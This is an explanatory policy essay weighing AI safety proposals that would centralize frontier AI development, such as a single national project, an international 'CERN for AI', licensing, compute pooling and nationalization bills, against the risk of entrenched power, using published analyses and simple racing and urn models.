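# Counting the Costs of Safety Measures That Centralize AI Development

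## Which safety proposals would centralize AI development

Several proposals for making advanced AI safer would leave fewer organizations in control of its development. A government might merge the leading laboratories into one, forbid anyone to train a powerful system without a permit, or take the largest data centres into common ownership. Firms might also agree to slow down. Supporters expect such measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe. But the measures can also create a new danger, because whoever runs the merged laboratory or issues the permits gains power that others may never get back.

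Centralization is a reduction in the number of independent actors who can develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) or who decide on its development, release and use. Merging six laboratories into two is centralization, and so is giving one office a veto over all six.

People who favour centralizing AI development mostly worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, or about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors through theft, publication or independent development. Theft is a worry because a trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Many authors tie these fears to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though they differ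 on how capable a system must be to qualify.

Opponents fear entrenched control, where a person, group, firm or state holds power that others can no longer remove or check. They also want to keep pluralism, meaning that many independent actors with different values have real power to shape AI and the future. A more familiar failure is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

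Counting these gains and losses requires a baseline, a view of what would happen without the measure. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites the group's earlier prediction that a race among companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Anyone who accepts that prediction already expects entrenched control in many futures without a central project, and should attribute to a measure only the control it adds. Someone who expects competition to keep power dispersed will attribute nearly all entrenched control under the measure to the measure itself.

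Given a baseline, one can calculate a break-even point, the value of an uncertain quantity at which expected gains equal expected losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single laboratory would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 7%, and that entrenched control would be half as bad as takeover. The laboratory would then break even if it raised the chance of entrenched control by six percentage points.

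### Training, computing power, release and access

A safety measure can centralize any of four things without centralizing the rest. The first is training, the process that produces a model, which takes more computing power, or "compute", than any other part of development. The second is ownership of compute, which is separate from training because developers can rent chips. The third is the decision whether to release a finished model outside the laboratory. The fourth is access, meaning who may use the model after release and on what terms.

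Training and access can be centralized separately. A laboratory with a monopoly on training could still sell its model to anyone with a credit card. Access can also be restricted while training remains competitive. Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned in 2026 that it considered its new Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. Anthropic alone decided who could use that model, while its rivals went on training their own.

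### How the proposals differ

A single project is the only laboratory or consortium allowed to develop frontier AI within a country, an alliance or the world. In the national version, a government merges the leading firms, or picks one and bars the others from frontier work. This is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, though Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A national project centralizes training by definition. It would probably also centralize the release decision and most frontier-scale compute, because nobody else would have a lawful use for that many chips in one place. Access to the model would depend on whether the government treated it as a secret or as a public service.

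The international version is usually called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. The label covers two quite different institutions. One would be a single project that does all frontier development. Ian Hogarth, as chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, argued for something in this direction, with safer research done in a controlled, centralized setting without a profit motive. The other institution would do safety research and leave building models to companies.

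Chatham House, the London policy institute, has examined the research version at length. Such a body would need its own data centres, secure funding, and privileged access to the companies' models and training data. It could supply things that private firms have little reason to pay for, such as robustness benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases. It could also give researchers a career outside the big laboratories. But it would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, and would depend on what the companies chose to share unless the law required them to share more. It would therefore centralize almost nothing, and if anything would add an independent actor.

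Most of the objections Chatham House lists are about whether the new body would work: cost, delay, safety researchers working too far from the models they study, and leaks when a laboratory hands over a copy of its model. Only one concerns power. It is that large technology firms would capture the body, which is the opposite of the usual fear. CERN's rules offer some protection, since each member state has one vote on the council and decisions pass by simple majority, so no single member can dominate. It is doubtful that this rule could survive in an exclusive laboratory, because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and each government would have to give up its own frontier industry in exchange for one vote among many.

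Licensing rules forbid training or releasing certain AI systems without a regulator's permission. They centralize development by giving the regulator a veto, but ownership does not change and any number of firms may hold a licence. A regulator that licenses training has a say over which systems are built and who may try to build them, whereas one that licenses only release lets companies build whatever they like and then wait for approval. Either kind of licensing can, as a side effect, reduce the number of developers if only large firms can afford to comply.

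Compute pooling places the chips and data centres used for frontier AI under shared ownership or control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained early on, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, why a government would start with hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. Frontier training often needs thousands of them in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and a few companies dominate key steps of their manufacture. Whoever controls the supply can therefore see who is developing what, steer resources toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules on other developers.

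Sastry and colleagues describe a dozen ways to use control over computing hardware, and they disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. A joint AI "megaproject" comes closest to pooling development. Other proposals would not centralize it, and some would disperse power. An international chip registry would only record where chips are. Redistributing compute across and within countries would create more developers, and requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run would divide a decision that one firm now makes alone.

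The same paper counts concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. It recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, imposing controls in advance only where the risk justifies them, and tying every control to procedural safeguards. It addresses its proposals to policymakers it describes as "ideally legitimate" authorities, and much depends on whether they are legitimate. Chips that a lawful government has pooled for safety would stay pooled if an illegitimate one replaced it. A junta, or an elected leader who refused to leave office, would inherit a monopoly on the means of making frontier AI and the controls that deny it to everyone else.

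Firms that agree on pacing share only the decision about how fast or how far to develop AI. Each keeps its own laboratory, chips and customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, want the laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people and to have safeguards ready before each further step. Such an agreement would leave fewer independent decision-makers, even if no laboratory closed.

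However, a slowdown does not have to reduce the number of AI developers. Under the plan AI Futures recommends, humanity would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would spread out development but make oversight more centralized, because governments would still need a joint system to verify the deal and catch covert projects.

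An international inspectorate would centralize oversight of AI without reducing the number of developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Chatham House names among the possible better models for AI, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but the states still own and run their reactors. An AI counterpart would audit chip inventories and training runs, report its findings, and leave decisions about them to others. If it could also halt a training run, it would become a licensing authority, with the same opportunities for abuse.

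### The position in late 2026

Only a few companies were developing frontier AI before any government adopted a measure that would centralize it. President Trump gathered industry leaders on September 29, 2026 to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop large models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs chips. China also has its own developers, and their open models are perhaps only months behind the American leaders, according to a Guardian article by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, summarized in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). A single American project would therefore reduce the number of American frontier developers from about five to one, and the world total by about four.

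The accord itself centralizes very little. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

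Every layer of the accord sits inside a single company or answers to that company's board. The accord doesn't give regulators a veto or let one firm control another. The companies jointly promise only to meet regularly and establish common standards, which might lead to agreed pacing or might go no further than meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, disagreed about its purpose. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

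Demands for public ownership went much further, and safety was often not the main reason for them. In June Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the federal government half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the resulting fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders expected dividends of about $1,000 a person at first. He also wanted the government to have voting shares so that the public could stop developments that would harm it. The companies would remain separate, and the number of laboratories need not fall. But control over them would be more centralized, because one board with half the votes in each company could probably block a major decision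 in all of them at once.

Trump was also interested in stakes, and spoke in June of arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Thierer cited reports in early June of preliminary talks between officials and both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a month later PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). A 5% stake would give the government little control. The danger is closer to regulatory capture, because a government that profits from a firm has a reason to regulate it less strictly.

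Two other proposals would take the companies over entirely. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the United States to consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable, because they think the laboratories would still be valuable to the public. The journalist Spencer Ackerman opposes any rescue. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the state to seize it without compensation under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Of the arguments for public ownership, this is the closest to a safety case, but it also raises the problem of entrenched control. Ackerman objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet seizure under a defence statute would, at least at first, give the technology to that same state.

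Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects all of these proposals. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and argues that both would have officials choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He says this would harm competition, innovation and free speech, and that broad taxes or generally applicable regulation could meet the same concerns. His objection to officials picking winners is strong against a single project and the Sanders fund, but weaker against a small non-voting stake, which gives officials money but few ways to influence the company.

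The most restrictive measure before Congress is a bill, introduced in September by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Because AI that only matches human performance would count, the ban would cover roughly what most authors call AGI.

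A superintelligence ban that binds everyone does not centralize control of the banned systems, since nobody has them. But the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) would also create a licensing scheme for advanced systems below the ban's threshold. It would pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level department had written rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The department, advised by a scientific board, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It would also enforce the ban, so much would depend on how its officials judged systems near the threshold. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

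| Proposal | What it centralizes | Who would hold control |
|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Training and release; probably compute; perhaps access | The national government, or the firm it picks |
| CERN for AI, exclusive | Training, release and frontier compute | A council of member states |
| CERN for AI, research only | Almost nothing | Companies keep development; a council runs the research |
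| Licensing | Permission to train or to release | A regulator |
| Compute pooling | Ownership or control of chips and data centres | Whoever governs the pool: one state or several |
| Agreed pacing | The speed and limits of development | The participating firms |
| Inspectorate on the IAEA model | Oversight only | Developers decide; inspectors report |
| Half-share in every large AI firm | Shareholder votes across all the firms | A board that the president appoints |
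| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Approval of advanced systems; nobody may build superintelligence | A federal department |

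## How published analyses compare one project with several

Few authors have compared a single AGI project with its alternatives in any detail, and those few reach different conclusions. They mostly agree that a comparison should cover racing, the theft of models, and who ends up with power, but they disagree about how large these effects are. Each also measures a proposal against a different alternative.

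### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote for the research organization Forethought and updated in March 2025. They ask what would follow if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. "Western" means mostly American, because they expect no serious contender outside the United States and China. Their definition of centralization is narrow. In the discussion under the forum version, they explain that it means only one project does pre-training, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, so a licensing rule would not count, however strict.

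Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the projects would reduce racing among Western companies and concentrate power further. They do not know by how much, because regulation could calm the race without a merger and a carefully designed single project could share its models widely. They cannot tell whether racing with China would rise or fall. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause, but China might respond by pooling its own. They are equally unsure whether model weights would be safer from theft, because a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target.

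Their best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad". They think concentrated power could lead to a permanent dictatorship, or leave too few people shaping the future, and that the benefits are too small to outweigh these risks. In their view, the US government could regulate several companies and help secure them, so a merger would add little safety. They hold this view loosely, but say no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

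Hadshar and Davidson list seven ways they could be wrong. Several projects might be impossible to secure, regulators might fail to restrain racing among Western companies, or China might lack the chips to respond to a merger of American projects. Someone might design a single project that reliably sells its services and cannot stage a coup, though Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing design. The good version of a single project might be easier to reach than the good version of several. Centralization might be inevitable, which would make the question moot. The danger of AI takeover, or of the spread of world-ending weapons, might outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

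The verdict is weakest on that trade-off, which the authors say they have not modelled. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single project would remove a tenth of the takeover risk but add two percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who puts the takeover risk at 8%, centralizing would reduce it by only 0.8 points, less than the added risk of dictatorship. For someone who puts it at 40%, the reduction would be 4 points, and the verdict would be reversed. When a commenter raised this problem, the authors replied that a higher estimate would not settle the matter, because centralizing might provoke China into racing harder and so make takeover more likely.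 They are right that a high starting risk magnifies the effect of centralizing on takeover risk, whether it raises or lowers that risk.

Another commenter compared each attempt at AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. If each draw independently carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one misaligned AGI is 5% with one project, 14% with three, and 26% with six. The commenter thought that attack is easier than defence, so one misaligned system might be enough for catastrophe. Davidson answered that one good project might instead save the rest, by finding an alignment method that others could copy or by showing experimentally that ordinary training produces dangerous goals. He thought this was true of current AI but could reverse once systems could design weapons capable of ending the world.

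The urn calculation depends heavily on the assumption that projects fail independently. If laboratories all train their models in much the same way, they would tend to fail together, and an extra project would add little danger but also little protection. Davidson later wrote that he had become more worried about racing, and that two projects were probably better than either one or six. His view favors some centralization in a country with about five frontier developers.

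### Good and bad versions

Hadshar and Davidson also claim that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A bad single project would give unchecked power to a small group with influence in the government. A good one might only pre-train and test models, then pass them to many private companies to adapt and sell. Several projects could operate under rules that waste safety researchers' time and prevent nothing, or under rules that reliably stop dangerous training.

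They conclude that people should work on measures that help in both cases, such as better security and ways to detect "secret loyalties" (hidden biases in an AI toward the people who built it). Other researchers have looked for ways to improve a single project in case one is created. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, recommends that a team separate from the people who manage the risk estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

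This claim is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The number of projects still matters, because it affects which version people get and whether they can keep it. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a monopoly sells cheap access as a matter of policy and can change that policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell to survive. They also expect the good versions of both arrangements to depend on a competent US government, so a government that would regulate companies badly would probably run a single project badly too.

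### An international project

William MacAskill reaches the opposite conclusion, also tentatively, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, a stricter definition than some authors use. He proposes that several governments, mainly democracies and including the United States, sponsor and oversee the project, and that its members ban frontier training outside it. His model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites.

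MacAskill compares the international project with three alternatives. A US-only government project would be less bureaucratic and might be better at protecting secrets, but an international one would constrain every member country and so reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be less feasible, and disputes in the Security Council could paralyse it. Regulated private companies would innovate more and concentrate power less, but the international project would be more likely to achieve a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment.

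MacAskill has most doubts when comparing the arrangement with private companies, the same comparison Hadshar and Davidson make. He worries that it would be very unusual, that it might make worse decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. In a footnote he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, and that a software-only intelligence explosion (runaway progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips) would be relatively muted. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly, which MacAskill wants largely so that developers have room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. They need less room if progress is gradual or if customers already insist on well-behaved AI.

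The plan would also bring AGI sooner, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. MacAskill accepts this, saying he would "gladly trade" it for more control over AGI's development, including the ability to stop. For anyone who doubts that the project would stop, the acceleration is a loss. His support is also specific to one design. He thinks most of the gain comes from combining a monopoly with limits on the leading country's power, yet his voting rules would give the United States a majority on ordinary decisions.

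### Widely owned companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a way to spread ownership more widely without a public project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any institution invented for AGI, that powerful shareholders would have a reason to resist confiscation, and that rival states sharing in the profits would have less reason to race or to sabotage the leader.

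Bostrom deliberately takes no side on how many companies there should be. If there were one, the government might help it buy up or suppress its rivals. If there were many, the model would be close to the situation in June 2025, when he wrote. He says the choice depends on whether AGI is like other technologies, where competition benefits customers, or so dangerous that the leading developer must be able to pause without losing its lead.

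His most concrete argument is about fairness. A nationalized American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the options on the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything). The nationalized project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

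That result reverses if inequality is measured by the share held by the top 1%. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and stock ownership is probably even more unequal. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project, no 1% of the world's population would hold more than about 24% of it. Open investment therefore includes more people but also gives more to those at the top, and the share at the top is probably the more important figure for judging entrenched control. In practice, though, Americans would not have equal influence over a national project. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project until he became president.

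Bostrom admits several weaknesses in the model. If AI advances quickly, regulation will lag behind, and the outcome will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. Close government supervision would help, but it would also alarm the investors whose confidence the model depends on. China might keep its own projects even if it owned many shares. An intergovernmental project could have the advantage if the world needed exactly one AGI project and China would close its laboratories for a joint project but not for an American company, though he considers that situation remote.

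### A partnership of allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership led by the United States, with allied governments and the leading Western companies as members. It would begin with a pilot training run on jointly bought chips. If that went well, it could absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield ranks it against a private and a national project on seven properties:

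| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety testing before release | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding violent conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse by the developer | Allied | Private | National |
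| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

If a first place counts as one point, a second as two and a third as three, so that lower totals are better, the allied project scores 10 and the other two score 16 each. These totals mean little because ranks do not show how far apart the options are. Feasibility also differs from the other properties because a project that never happens delivers none of them.

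The allied project's top rank on misuse depends on the allies having real influence. Yet Belfield expects the United States to remain the primary decision-maker, with allies and companies only notified or consulted. Their main leverage would be the threat to leave and take their money, talent and chip supplies with them. That threat would be strongest at the start and would weaken once the United States had a finished model running in data centres on its own soil.

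Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring ever larger and more expensive concentrations of compute. Belfield says the proposal would be much less compelling if more compute stopped improving models, or if better algorithms or training across scattered sites made the concentration unnecessary.

### The choice of baseline

Belfield ranks private companies last on safety and security because they compete for customers, answer to shareholders and cannot match a state's defences. But the same paper begins with a plan to regulate them by requiring risk assessments before training, approval before release and much stricter security. If that plan worked, the private option would look considerably better, which would weaken the case for a joint project.

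An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline can matter. Suppose that AI takeover and entrenched control are equally bad and cannot both happen, and that the chances are these:

| Arrangement | AI takeover | Entrenched control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated race | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Single project | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Well-regulated competition | 9% | 4% | 13% |

The single project's total risk is 18%, which is seven percentage points lower than the race's and five higher than that of well-regulated competition. If regulation works with probability *q*, and companies otherwise race, competition carries a total risk of 25 − 12*q* percent. The single project is therefore the better choice only if *q* is below 7/12, or about 58%.

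Much of the disagreement between the published analyses depends on how likely regulation is to work. Hadshar and Davidson think it "pretty feasible" to regulate racing among Western companies, and say that the failure of regulation would change their minds. MacAskill is most hesitant about power when he compares his project with well-regulated private firms. Bostrom mainly compares open investment with nationalization and with closely held companies. His arguments may show that open investment is better than either, but they give little reason to prefer one company to several.

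Well-regulated competition is partly centralized. The commenter who proposed the urn argued that rules strict enough to control who trains which models already amount to centralization. Hadshar and Davidson reject the label because the companies would stay separate and no single project would have sole control of the technology. That difference is real, but a regulator who can veto every large training run still has a great deal of power. A fair estimate of the risk of entrenched control under regulated competition has to include the chance that the regulator abuses that power.

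Some analyses use a baseline that restricts AI development more than competition does. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a treaty in which NATO members and China cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and asks when they should relax the cap. Compared with this baseline, a joint AGI project that exceeded the cap would speed up development, so its supporters would have to justify extra takeover risk as well as extra concentration of power. Finke expects models to keep improving under the treaty through better data and algorithms, so it would not be a complete pause.

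Analysts must also decide whether to compare one project with several at the same date or at the same level of capability. A commenter objected that Hadshar and Davidson compare them at the same date, when a single project with pooled chips would have better models and so attract more thieves. The commenter argued that at equal capability the temptation to steal would be the same and the single project would have better defences. Hadshar and Davidson replied that a national AGI project would itself convince China that the technology was decisive, and so provoke more determined attacks at any level of capability. Even so, an analyst who counts faster progress as a cost because it leaves less time for safety work would be double counting if they also counted it as a cause of theft.

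A fair comparison also requires equally realistic assumptions about both sides. Bostrom asks readers not to judge his model against a world in which all of humanity cooperates perfectly. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to compare a carefully designed international project with companies as they behave today, or ideal regulation with the government project that a particular administration would actually run.

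### Whether centralization is inevitable

The choice between one project and several would matter less if AI development would end up in one project anyway. Some people argue that it will, so it makes sense to start shaping a good single project early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow if centralization were inevitable, but they do not accept that it is.

Economies of scale are one reason to expect a single project, since training might become so expensive that only one could afford it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that two projects can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, because each could take half the revenue and still cover its costs. They add that antitrust law discourages monopolies. Their calculation is a little too simple, because competitors cut prices and would therefore share less revenue than a monopolist would earn. Even so, the market has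 not yet produced a single winner. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several models of roughly equal performance competing for business, and argues that the US government is using this competition as a tool of governance.

Even if AI projects are evenly matched today, one could pull ahead after automating AI research. A small lead could grow as better AI built better AI, until that project had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a version of this argument in which several advanced AIs start out together and one eventually dominates the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says a project could gain such an advantage if the intelligence explosion is large enough, but also considers a future in which progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. In the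 forum version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, going from a large lead to world domination depends on other actors failing to intervene quickly.

Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this danger, but they think good countermeasures could make it very small. Governments could supervise how the leader trains and uses its models, and require it to sell cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. These measures might well work, which is a good answer to the claim that one project must win. They give much less reason to expect that several will survive, because governments would have to impose them before the leader became strong enough to refuse.

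National security is the remaining reason to expect a single project. Hadshar and Davidson expect heavy government involvement, but note that it can take the form of contracts and partnerships. The American defence industry is a good precedent. Bostrom describes how the government typically owns no stake in firms such as Lockheed Martin, yet controls much of what they do as their main customer and through security clearances and officials stationed in their plants. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, because buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this pattern, since it left all six companies separate.

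Even if one project were certain to prevail eventually, governments might be wrong to merge the laboratories now. Each additional year with several developers would leave more outsiders able to recognize abuse and more time to agree on limits for the winner.

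## Whether fewer developers means less racing

Supporters of centralization mainly hope that it will reduce racing. A company that fears losing to a rival may skip tests, release a model early or refuse to pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Having fewer rivals would seem to help, but how much depends on why developers cut corners and who is left in the race.

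### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

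A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters. If *μ* is small, a mediocre team can win by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s*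 = *μ*/(*en*).

If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on *Δ*, the best team's lead over the second. To win, the second team would have to set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. When the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, winning at such low safety is worth no more to the second team than losing, so it stops trying. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more careful. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of the three settings.

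These choices lead to the following chances of disaster:

| What a team knows | When *μ* is small | When *μ* is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), for μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these results for two teams and for five:

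| What a team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk when skill matters little (*μ* = 1), whatever the teams know. When skill matters a lot (*μ* = 10), the effect depends on what they know. Teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions whether there are two of them or five. If all capabilities are public, the risk is more than twice as high with five teams as with two, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

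If teams know only their own capabilities, five teams are safer than two at *μ* = 10. A team takes risks only if its capability is below a threshold, which is 2 with two teams and 5 with five. The most capable team always wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of that is 4% with two teams and about 3% with five. Even when it happens, the best of five teams is likely to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, and so more careful.

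Today's AI companies can see one another's released models but not the ones still in testing. This situation is closest to the model's public setting, where an extra team adds risk at any value of *μ*. The model therefore supports the claim that fewer developers would race less.

In the model, teams can also reduce racing without merging, by lowering the enmity between them. When teams know nobody's capability, *e* and *n* affect the risk only through their product, so halving enmity lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging. The cross-ownership Bostrom proposes might have a similar effect, since a firm that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins.

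The model understates the risk from a single project because it assumes that racing is the only cause of disaster. Its formulas need at least two teams, but a team with no rivals would have no reason to give up any safety, so its chance of disaster would be zero. A real project with no rivals could still cause a disaster by mistake.

Teams in this model also choose only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader eventually pauses purely out of self-interest to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels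 of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Two profit-seeking firms might therefore slow down without a merger, provided they think the danger is serious enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that this is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The earlier model suggests nearly the reverse, that ignorance makes everyone safer. In a single race, learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners, but over a longer contest the same knowledge lets it respond if the rival speeds up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also finds that revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk, and that states compete less when they discover that they are far apart. Fudenberg and Koh's result covers only two firms, and five would presumably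 find it harder to monitor one another.

### More draws from the urn

The urn argument gives a separate reason to want fewer developers, because each extra project adds risk even if none of them hurries. If four independent projects each have a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. On this view, merging the four into one would reduce the risk by 13.5 percentage points.

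Merging projects reduces risk less if they tend to fail together. Suppose about half of each project's 5% risk comes from a flaw in methods that all four use. Then there is a 2.5% chance that all four fail at once, and each project has about a 2.6% chance of failing by itself. The chance that at least one fails is about 12%, and merging would reduce it by 7 points. If the whole risk came from shared flaws, it would be 5% with any number of projects, and merging would not reduce it.

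The merged project could also be more dangerous than each of the original four. To cancel the reduction in risk from merging, it would have to be about 3.7 times as dangerous as each of them if their risks were independent, but only 2.4 times if they shared half their risk. This is a real possibility because pooled chips would let the merged project train larger models sooner.

The number of projects is also only a rough measure of the number of draws. A laboratory that trains a new frontier model every few months makes a new draw each time, and a merged project might train as many risky models as the separate projects would have. Merging reduces the number of draws only if the merged project is more selective about what it trains.

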